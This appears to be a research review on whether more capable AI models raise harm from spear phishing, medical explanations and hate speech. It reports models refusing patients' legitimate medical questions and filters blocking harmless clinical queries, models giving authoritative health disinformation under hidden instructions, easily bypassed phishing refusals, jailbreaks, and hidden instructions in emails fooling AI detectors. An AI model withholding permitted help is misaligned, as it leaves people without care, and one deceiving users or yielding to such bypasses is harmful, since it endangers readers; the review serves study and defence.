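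The cost per click is more informative. At three cents an email and a click rate of 10.4%, each click cost the model's operator about 29 cents. The human needed seven minutes per email. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, that is $2.33 an email and about $9.60 a click, 33 times the operator's cost per click. Writing to all 4,010 people by hand would take about 470 hours, compared with two days for one processor.

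The model's emails were less convincing than an expert's but far cheaper. In the expected-harm calculation, this increases both the number of attempts and the effect of each compared with generic phishing. On these figures, a criminal with one valuable target should still prefer a skilled human, while one who wants any foothold in a large organisation should prefer the model.

### Two earlier experiments

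The best-known earlier results come from Fred Heiding's group at Harvard. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), the group recruited 112 people at a university, told them to expect marketing emails, and sent each of them one of four Starbucks offers. Click rates were 19% to 28% for an ordinary phishing email and 30% to 44% for one from GPT-4. Emails that people wrote with the V-Triad, a set of rules for making deceptive messages credible and relevant, reached 69% to 79%, and emails made by combining GPT-4 with those rules reached 43% to 81%. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) gives the last three rates as 37%, 74% and 62%, the midpoints of these ranges.

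*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 participants. For the automated emails, GPT-4o researched each recipient and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. Of the people who received these, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Letting people correct the models' work raised the rate only to 56%, while ordinary spam got 12%. Most models refused when the researchers openly asked for phishing, but the refusals were easy to get around, and no model refused to research a target. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same trial.

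The significant improvement that the 2024 preprint reports over the previous year may partly or wholly reflect changes in method rather than progress by the models. The models' rate rose from about 37% to 54%, and from half the experts' rate to the same rate. But the 2023 email was the same for everyone, while the 2024 emails drew on research about each recipient. The 2024 instructions to the model also included the V-Triad and other persuasion techniques. The closest counterpart from 2023 is therefore GPT-4 with the V-Triad, and its midpoint was 62%, higher than the 54% a year later.

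The tie with human experts is also less impressive than it sounds. The experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25 people, while the model wrote a separate one for each person. The experts' rate had dropped from 69–79% to 54% since the first experiment, and the rate for ordinary phishing had dropped too, so the participants or the emails must have differed in other ways. With groups this small, the true rate behind the 54% could easily be anywhere from 35% to 72%. Better models may well have contributed to the change, but these experiments can't show how much.

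Both sets of click rates are far above those at Braunschweig. Participants had signed up to receive emails, and in 2024 they had also supplied their university and field of work, which made them easy to identify online. The Braunschweig figures are therefore a better guide to click rates in real inboxes.

### Judging messages without sending them

Sending highly personal deceptive messages to people who have not consented raises ethical problems, so several recent studies instead ask participants what they would do if they received one. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) is one of these, a pilot study at Brigham Young University. Its final version appeared in August 2026, and KSL covered the research that September under the headline *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*.

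Each of 25 participants ranked 12 text messages written for them, six by GPT-4 and six by students, and marked the point above which they would click. They said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The interval for this 6.7-point difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's, so the study doesn't establish that either was more convincing. The students were novices who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, although the researchers had removed the unusable messages. Participants were more likely to say they would click on longer messages, and GPT-4's lead shrank after adjusting for length and topic.

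The subject of a message affected whether participants said they would click more than whether a person or GPT-4 had written it. They said they would click on 38% of messages about their job, but only 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted online. They correctly guessed who had written a message 52% of the time, which is close to chance. According to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), the work began about three years earlier, so it shows little about current models.

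*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, tested how much personal detail helps. GPT-4o wrote simulated phishing emails for 180 American workers, who knew what they were judging. The share of emails they said they would click on rose from 31.9% when the model knew only the workplace to 43.0% when it also knew the person's name, job title, duties, a coworker and a shared project. KSL's claim that mentioning a coworker makes a click 2.3 times as likely appears to come from this comparison, in which the *odds* rose by a factor of 2.29 but the share rose by a factor of 1.35.

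Personal details could also backfire. One participant became suspicious of a request for lesson plans because they didn't write any. This may partly explain why long profiles didn't help at Braunschweig, since more facts give a model more chances to get one wrong. Among people who would not click, the share who would report the email as phishing fell from 37% to 28% as the detail increased. This matters because security teams rely on staff to report attacks.

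Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails seemed, from 1 to 5. Model-written emails based on their targets' Instagram posts averaged 2.75, and real spear-phishing emails from an industry database averaged 4.44. Participants also rated the model-written emails as slightly less suspicious than legitimate emails, but the legitimate emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron and may have looked odd out of context. The participants were not the people the emails were written for, so they could judge whether an email sounded plausible but not whether its details were right.

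### Does a better model write better phishing?

Testing this properly would mean giving several models the same facts and instructions, randomly assigning each recipient an email from one of the models, and counting clicks. None of these studies does so. Heiding's team considered comparing models in their 101-person experiment but decided they had too few participants.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues gave five models the same prompt template for writing phishing emails. GPT-4 scored best overall, but the scores came from other language models, which rated the text and not its effect on recipients. The five models could also decline to write an email when they had too little information. Gemini produced 1,423 emails and the open-weight Gemma 5,045, so their scores cover different sets of targets.

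Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, counted clicks by model among 108 older volunteers. The volunteers clicked on 8 of 91 emails from Meta's models, 3 of 83 from Grok, 1 of 22 from Claude, and none of the 40 from DeepSeek or the 33 from GPT. However, each model wrote different emails, and twelve clicks are far too few to rank five developers.

The only comparison repeated over several years comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells anti-phishing training. According to SecurityWeek, Hoxhunt found its AI-written spear phishing 31% less effective than that of human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. The company calls this a 55% improvement, which is the sum of the two figures, but the AI's success relative to the humans' rose by about 80%, from 0.69 to 1.24. This is the most direct evidence of improvement over time, but Hoxhunt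 has a commercial interest in the threat, and the software and instructions around the models may have improved too.

An experiment would need about 3,800 recipients per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 10% and 12%. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% would take about 700 per model. A university the size of Braunschweig could therefore detect a large difference between a few models, but not a small one.

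### Evidence from real crime

Criminals use language models for fraud. Heiding and Lermen cite an OpenAI report that the company had disrupted more than forty malicious networks using its models, and an Anthropic report on countering misuse of Claude. They also describe work by Reuters journalists on scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force abducted people to defraud victims with the help of chatbots. Developers' reports can establish that such use happens, but not what share of phishing it accounts for or whether it makes the fraud more successful. Developers also cannot see what people do on their own computers with open-weight models, the kind that wrote the personalised emails at Braunschweig.

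Official statistics do not show an obvious surge in phishing. The FBI received about 115,000 phishing complaints in 2019 and about 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding's 2024 preprint. In 2025, the latest full year available, it received 191,561 complaints, with losses of $215.8 million, or about $1,100 per complaint, according to Francia and colleagues. Complaints fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, while models became much better and cheaper.

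This is weak evidence that models have made little difference. The count covers only people who noticed the fraud and reported it, and the survey of American workers suggests that people may report well-tailored emails less often. The FBI also has a separate category for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier, and a successful spear-phishing email may be counted there instead. The $215.8 million is small beside the nearly $4.9 billion that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing to online fraud of all kinds in 2024. Industry data also point the other way. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded just over a million attacks in the first quarter of 2025, which Francia and colleagues describe as historically high. We can't tell from any of these figures whether a model wrote the messages.

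### Models as phishing detectors

The same models can help defenders. People are mediocre at spotting phishing even when they are looking for it. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 participants each sorted 146 emails. They accepted 25.3% of the phishing emails as legitimate and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better in the test by Heiding and colleagues, catching 97.25% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. That rate matters greatly because most email is genuine. Suppose 100 of an office's 10,000 emails are phishing, and a filter catches 97 of them and wrongly flags 2.4% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 238 genuine emails, so more than two thirds of its alarms will be false.

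*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of genuine English emails, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o and 24.1% for Grok-3. In Bangla the rates were 30.6% for Claude, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 44.1% for Grok. All three models caught at least 88.9% of the phishing, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of only nine phishing emails, so the detection rates are very rough. Attackers who reworded their emails, hid instructions to the model in them or switched languages succeeded 10% to 40% of the time.

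Criminals can also run their drafts through the same detectors before sending them. As with the bank's fraud warning, the text alone may not reveal that an email is phishing. At Braunschweig, the university's commercial spam filter flagged 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on their attacks. The sender names would have been a better clue, because the campaign reused them. Heiding and Lermen favour cryptographic proof of who sent a message, which doesn't depend on how well the message is written. Czybik and colleagues place more emphasis on limiting the damage after a click, for example by requiring a second proof of identity as well as a password. Even after a warning and training material, about one in 25 of their recipients clicked on a generic password notice much like those in earlier exercises.

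## When does explaining a medical procedure become harmful?

A medical explanation can lead to injury in three ways. In *misuse*, someone uses a correct explanation to hurt a person. In an *unsafe attempt*, someone who means no harm follows a correct explanation without the skill, equipment or help to do so safely. In a *plausible falsehood*, the explanation is wrong but reads like a correct one.

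According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. Even a rare kind of bad answer will therefore reach many of them.

### One question from three people

Suppose three people ask a model how a doctor drains an abscess, a pocket of pus under the skin.

A patient having the procedure tomorrow wants to know what it will be like. A good answer describes the procedure in a sentence or two, and the rest covers pain, healing, wound care and signs that something has gone wrong.

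A trainee who will perform the procedure under supervision needs the most detailed of the three answers, covering the reasons for each step, the parts of the body to avoid, and the cases a beginner should hand to a senior colleague.

Someone who cannot get to a doctor may be thinking of cutting into an abscess at home. A good answer explains why that is dangerous, what home care is reasonable in the meantime, and which symptoms mean going to an emergency department whatever the cost. It also suggests cheaper or remote help, such as a pharmacist, a nurse's phone line or a free clinic, because "see a doctor" on its own is useless to someone who can't.

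People with different reasons for asking might type the same sentence, so the model has to guess or ask. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people without medical training preferred a chatbot that first asked about their circumstances to the standard version of the same model, and found it more helpful. Asking works for people with a reason to answer truthfully, including patients and people without access to care, but it does little to stop someone willing to pose as a trainee.

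### Misuse

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of misuse. The researchers wrote 1,100 dangerous medical requests in ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and the use of drugs in sexual assault. About 40% were disguised as professional or forensic questions. The researchers consider their benchmark, MEDHARM, a harder test of dangerous detail than earlier ones such as MedSafetyBench (2024), which centres on general principles of medical safety. A language model judged whether each answer contained anything unsafe and whether it gave concrete, usable steps.

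| Model | Any unsafe content | Usable harmful steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| The same size of Llama 3.1, UltraMedical version | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| The same size of Llama 3.1, another medical version | 4.8% | 4.0% |

These results reflect each model's willingness to answer rather than its capability. The small general-purpose Llama gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, and GPT-5.5 gave more than its predecessor, GPT-5.3. This willingness depends on how each developer trained its model to refuse.

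Further training on medical material raised the share of unsafe responses from 1.6% to 61.2% in one medical version of Llama, but only to 4.8% in another. Li and colleagues conclude that medical training can weaken refusal. The difference between the two versions suggests that the training method matters more than the medical knowledge.

An average can also hide a serious weakness in one category. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the requests that presented chemical or biological weapons as a medical matter. These made up about 83 of its roughly 96 unsafe answers in the whole test, so it did fairly well in the other nine categories.

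When a model does comply, greater capability makes misuse worse, because a more accurate and specific answer is easier to use. Li and colleagues did not compare the answers with a search engine or a pharmacology textbook, so their figures do not measure uplift. The researchers also did not connect any answer to a real injury.

### Unsafe attempts

For unsafe attempts, capability works in both directions. A clearer explanation helps people avoid mistakes, but may also persuade more of them to try:

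$$\text{injuries} = \text{people who try} \times \text{share of attempts that go wrong}$$

Suppose 100 people without access to care ask a model how to do a minor procedure. If the model refuses, 60 try it anyway and 20% of those attempts go wrong, causing 12 injuries. If the model explains the procedure well, 80 try it and 10% of the attempts go wrong, causing 8 injuries, so the explanation prevents injuries overall. But if only 20 people would have tried it after a refusal, refusing leads to 4 injuries and explaining still leads to 8.

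These numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. People who favour answering tend to assume that the person will attempt the procedure regardless, while people who favour refusing assume that the answer will lead them to attempt it. Either side can be right, depending on the procedure and how desperate the person is. A capable model can lower both factors if it explains the danger well enough to deter some people and tells the rest when to stop.

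There is good evidence that models help beginners write step-by-step instructions, although it comes from the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts writing virus-recovery protocols had 4.7 times the odds of success with a model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. In the earlier example, where 20% of people with only the internet succeeded, that interval would put success with a model between 41% and 66%. The Institute scores protocols out of ten for feasibility, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It also had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores.

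The participants wrote a plan for handling biological material, and the outcome was whether the plan was feasible, so the result is not a medical one. Nobody had to hold a blade steady or notice that a patient was reacting badly to an anaesthetic. A failed experiment can usually be repeated without the injury that a botched procedure causes. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues also found no clear advantage for novices with models once they had to do the physical work.

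An untrained person with a sound written plan is at risk of attempting a medical procedure unsafely, because the plan may give them too much confidence. But models can now help during practical work as well as before it. By mid-2025 the Institute had seen models outperform experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs. Similar help with a wound might prevent some injuries, though it can't replace a supervisor who can take over.

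Even when no manual skill is involved, a correct answer may not reach the person who needs it. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025, since published in a journal). According to the summary in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), the models identified the medical condition 94.9% of the time when researchers tested them alone, but people who used those models for medical advice did no better than a control group.

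One likely reason is that a written test case contains the relevant symptoms, while a worried person has to work out which ones to mention and then pick out the important part of the reply. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Physicians who reviewed answers for OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, was less likely than doctors to fail to ask for needed context. But they reviewed written answers to sample conversations, so this doesn't show that ordinary users now make better decisions.

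Doctors also miss some of the benefit of AI advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American physicians six cases each, some with ordinary references and some with access to GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their treatment plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone and often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Those who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages on average. If trained physicians overlook good advice from a model, a more knowledgeable model won't by itself solve the problem for patients.

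### Plausible falsehoods

A false explanation of a medical procedure may be the model's own mistake or something a person told it to write. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but the falsehoods it writes on request are more convincing.

Mistakes have become much rarer. In September 2026, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Exam questions are tidier than real ones, so OpenAI built HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it and wrote different marking criteria for each conversation.

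HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench, covers questions from clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, so the scores probably understate how well models handle ordinary questions.

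GPT-5.5 Instant later did even better. In a comparison of 3,500 responses, physicians rated its answers higher than those written by other physicians. OpenAI also reports that, in real use, the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI built the tests and sells the product, and it doesn't give the starting rate, but the direction of the change is consistent with the exam results.

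The remaining errors matter more than average scores indicate. In early HealthBench results, performance dropped by about a third when researchers looked at a model's worst answers instead of its typical ones. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues independently tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They presented 60 cases in 16 variations each and compared the chatbot's advice on urgency with that of three physicians. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overestimated that of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Missing an emergency is the worse error because it can delay lifesaving treatment.

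Later models may have improved on this, and OpenAI lists recognising urgent cases among the gains in GPT-5.5 Instant. But a Google health agent that outperformed the company's Gemini model in a *Nature* study still had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries, Diaz (2026) reports in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*.

The most common serious errors may be omissions. Wu and colleagues tested models on cases that general physicians had referred to specialists, and scored the advice using expert ratings of thousands of actions it could include or avoid. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The scoring was strict, since an action that an answer implied but didn't state could count as missing. Still, omissions are hard for readers to detect, because every sentence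 in an incomplete answer may be true.

Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy can make this worse, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. That is plausible, but their trial did not show it. Doctors in the trial had the opposite problem and ignored good advice.

In a July 2026 lawsuit, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports. According to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice*, he was having an embolism, a blocked blood vessel, and the chatbot comforted him instead of telling him to get help. These are the plaintiff's claims, but the alleged failure is false reassurance, the same kind of failure that the triage test measured.

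### Falsehoods on purpose

A person can also instruct a model to mislead. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) gave five leading models hidden instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone, with precise figures and invented references to respected journals. The researchers then asked each model ten questions, such as whether sunscreen causes skin cancer, and asked each question twice.

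Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. In Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025), senior author Ashley Hopkins stressed that the models don't normally behave this way. But someone who consults a health chatbot on a website can't see its instructions. The team also built a similar chatbot in OpenAI's public store of customised versions of ChatGPT, and found others there that were already giving out health disinformation (University of South Australia, 2025).

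A follow-up study, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), tested six ordinary chatbots in November 2025, this time without access to hidden instructions. The researchers made 30 direct requests for disinformation, 30 that asked the chatbot to play a character and 30 that asked for fiction.

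| Chatbot | Direct | Character | Fiction | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

Medical ability can't explain these differences. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot ran closely related OpenAI models, yet ChatGPT produced no disinformation and Copilot produced it 60 times. Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023, so its safeguards got worse while its underlying model got better. Gemini blocked all the direct requests but almost none of the disguised ones, so its refusals depended on the wording.

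The two studies used different access and different prompts, so the second study's zeros don't prove that the developers had fixed the weakness found in the first. Neither study measured whether anyone believed the answers, but there are reasons to expect that people would. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that models tend to give a false claim a causal story and scientific-sounding language, both of which make it more believable and easier to remember. Costello and colleagues found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as well as they could lower it.

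Sometimes the falsehood comes from the user, who may not know it is false. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine found that chatbots readily repeated and elaborated on invented medical details in questions. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* reports that a short built-in warning meaningfully reduced these errors. Better judgement helps directly here, because a model that recognises a made-up disease can tell the user it does not exist.

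### The cost of refusing

These dangers justify caution, but people ask medical questions because they have medical problems to deal with. A parent whose child has swallowed pills needs to know immediately whether to call for help. Someone caring for a dying relative at home needs to understand the patient's medicines. A model that refuses such questions because they mention overdoses or sedatives can leave people worse off than a less cautious model would.

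Wu and colleagues' benchmark compared models' advice with giving no advice at all. Giving no advice carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the advice of any model they evaluated. A refusal isn't quite the same, because the person may get help elsewhere, but it comes close for somebody who has nowhere else to go.

Gringras, a physician, tried to measure the harm of withholding medical information by writing 60 medical scenarios and testing six models on them. In most scenarios, the right clinical answer conflicted with the caution a model was likely to show. In 22 pairs, the same case came once from a patient and once from a doctor.

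One patient had taken an anti-anxiety drug for three years and had ten days of pills left. The psychiatrist had retired, the family doctor would not prescribe the drug, and the next appointment was six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a schedule for reducing the dose. It refused in all five graded answers, but gave a schedule all five times when a psychiatrist asked about the same case.

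The refusals are easier to defend than they first appear, even though the model seemed to withhold vital knowledge from the person who most needed it. In every refusal, the model warned against stopping the drug suddenly, listed the signs of an emergency and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, which at least helped with the patient's main need, a further supply of the drug. Ten days is also too short to come off the drug safely, as the model told the psychiatrist, and no guideline supports the particular schedule in Gringras's reference answer.

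The size of the effect depends on which model marks the answers. On a scale from 0 to 4 for harm by omission, the five models' answers to patients were on average 0.38 points worse than their answers to doctors. Those marks came from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models. When Gemini 3 Flash marked a different set of answers, the gap was 0.22, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.36. With two other models as markers, the gaps were 0.16 and 0.07, which could be due to chance. For Opus's answers alone, the gap was 0.65 by its own marking and 0.06 by Gemini's.

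Much of this disagreement is about what counts as help. Under Gemini's marking rules, an answer that offered at least one practical way forward, such as a referral to an emergency department, could score no worse than 1. Physicians who used the same rules mostly agreed with Gemini. But such a referral amounts to a polite dismissal if the person can't afford to go.

Gringras's checklist of necessary actions gives more specific evidence of withholding. Models covered 68.9% of the actions likely to conflict with safety training when a patient asked, and 82.0% when a doctor did. For other actions, they covered 71.2% and 72.9%. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the gap, since it appears mainly where caution would be expected. But Opus did this marking too, and the paired questions differed in wording and detail as well as in who was asking. Gringras also predicted that models with more safety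 training would show larger gaps. The results didn't support this, but five models are too few to rule it out.

Filters around a model can be worse than the model itself at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested several filters on their 1,100 dangerous requests and on 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, blocked 98.6% of the dangerous requests but also 7.4% of the harmless questions, including one about relieving breathing difficulties in dying patients. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous requests.

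If one medical question in 1,000 were malicious, Llama Guard would block about 75 harmless questions for every dangerous one it caught. It can also make a good refusal worse. Without the filter, the small Llama model in the table above usually declined dangerous requests and pointed people towards safe help, scoring 96.2 out of 100 for doing so. Adding Llama Guard cut unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, but it also cut that score to 1.3. A bare error message is less helpful to someone asking about ways to end their life than a reply that directs them to a crisis line. Some developers now train models to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing outright, which suits medicine better.

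Helping a patient reduce a drug can also be a fatal error. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a family sued OpenAI over the death of a woman who, they allege, had followed ChatGPT's coaching to cut down and stop her epilepsy medication. The case is close to the reverse of Gringras's scenario, since the alleged harm came from giving help. A model that always refused such help would have avoided this harm, while one that always gave it would have satisfied the patient with ten days of pills. Unlike that patient, the woman could presumably have kept taking her medication, which her doctor had prescribed.

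Documented injuries from refusals are much harder to find than those from harmful advice, but this is weak evidence that refusals rarely cause injury. Harmful advice leaves a chat log that a family can take to a lawyer. After a refusal, the person may stop their medication without help or follow advice from a worse source, and nobody is likely to connect the injury with the chatbot.

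## Do stronger models write more damaging hate speech?

The United Nations defines hate speech as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are, such as their religion, nationality or gender. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this definition in a large study of hate speech written by language models.

*Targeted* hate speech also draws on knowledge of the group it attacks, such as which episodes in the group's history still hurt, how its members talk, and what they or their neighbours fear. A general insult doesn't require this knowledge, so if more capable models write more damaging hate speech, the difference should be clearest in targeted hate speech.

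### Explicit and implicit hate

Explicit hate speech uses slurs, threats or openly degrading statements, while implicit hate speech conveys the same contempt indirectly. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies six common ways of doing this in Chinese and English posts: irony, metaphor, puns, abbreviations, idioms and the private vocabulary of an online community.

Skill adds little to explicit hate speech, because anyone can type a slur, but a model can produce more of it than a person can. Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Bots running the model wrote 15,000 posts in one day, about a tenth of everything posted on the platform.

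Implicit hate takes more skill to write than explicit hate, since the writer has to predict what readers will infer. But models could already write it in 2022. ToxiGen, a dataset from that year, contains 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. Many are harmless, but many others disparage a group in superficially polite language without slurs. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) describes this kind of text.

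### A falling detection score

For HateBench, Shen and colleagues gave six models the same short prompts about 34 groups, some negative and some neutral or positive. They sent each prompt on its own and inside each of two jailbreaks, which gave 1,836 responses per model. They labelled the responses by hand and discarded the refusals, which left 7,838 samples, 3,641 of them hateful. They then tested eight hate speech detectors on these samples.

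The F1 score of Perspective, a widely used hate speech detector from Google, fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from the more capable GPT-4. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle to identify hate speech from newer models.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful texts that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

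If a detector flags 100 texts, 80 of them correctly, and there are 160 hateful texts in all, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. HateBench calculates one F1 for hateful text and another for harmless text, then averages them. The average doesn't show whether a detector lost points by missing hateful text or by flagging harmless text.

Perspective lost points because of false alarms. It correctly cleared 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 used swear words for emphasis, even in compliments, and 53% of its harmless samples contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

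The published figures imply that Perspective flagged about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful samples and about 98% of GPT-4's. Since it missed a smaller share of GPT-4's hate, the fall in F1 is not evidence that GPT-4 wrote subtler hate. Another detector, TweetHate, scored almost the same on both models (0.840 and 0.824).

The two models differed much more in how often they wrote hate. Given the same prompts, GPT-3.5 produced 1,079 hateful samples (59% of its responses) and GPT-4 produced 321 (17%). Under the expected-harm formula, each of GPT-4's hateful texts would have to do about 3.4 times as much damage as each of GPT-3.5's for the two models to have equal expected harm.

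### The same test on newer models

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiment and added three newer models.

| Model | Hateful responses out of 1,836, original study | Hateful responses out of 1,836, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
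| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 |
| gpt-oss-20b | not tested | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT were the same versions in both studies, yet their counts rose in the rerun, and OPT's more than doubled. This may be partly because GPT-5-mini labelled the rerun's samples instead of people. It agreed with human labels on 87.6% of 900 samples, and it mislabelled harmless text as hateful more often than the reverse. The zeros for gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5-nano look more reliable, because a human check of 100 samples from each found no errors.

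The two models resisted a particular set of prompts and two published jailbreaks, but these zeros don't measure what the models could write if someone got past their refusals. The small Mistral model wrote hate in 68% of its responses, so someone who wants large amounts of crude abuse doesn't need a leading model.

The newest models in the rerun date from August 2025, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. *HarmProfile*, which included some 2026 models, found only a weak link between capability and harmfulness.

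Shen and colleagues also found that small automated changes in wording could get most hateful text past the detectors they attacked. Becker and colleagues found that a newer OpenAI detector was only slightly harder to fool.

### Hostility presented as reasonable argument

HateBench did not score explicit and implicit hate separately. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) compared hateful social media posts with model-written "soft" versions, which contain no slurs or threats. Soft hate appeals to shared values such as safety or tradition and leads readers to conclude that a group deserves exclusion. It tested 12 detectors on 4,745 original posts, a soft version of each, and two further versions that were more veiled. The table gives the share of posts that some of the detectors recognised as hate.

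| Detector | Original posts | Soft version | Most veiled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa, an older classifier | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.2% | 16.5% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 97.4% | 73.5% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 21.2% |

Part of the fall in detection comes from the texts themselves. Trained annotators who checked a sample found a valid hostile message in 85% of the soft versions but only 64% of the most veiled ones, so people may not have recognised some of the "missed" hate either. But the average detector still caught far less than the annotators did.

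The main test also contained no harmless posts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. This makes it hard to tell whether Gemma scored high because it judged posts well or because it tends to flag too much. General capability doesn't explain the ranking, since DeepSeek-V3.1 is far larger than this version of Gemma and caught about half as much soft hate.

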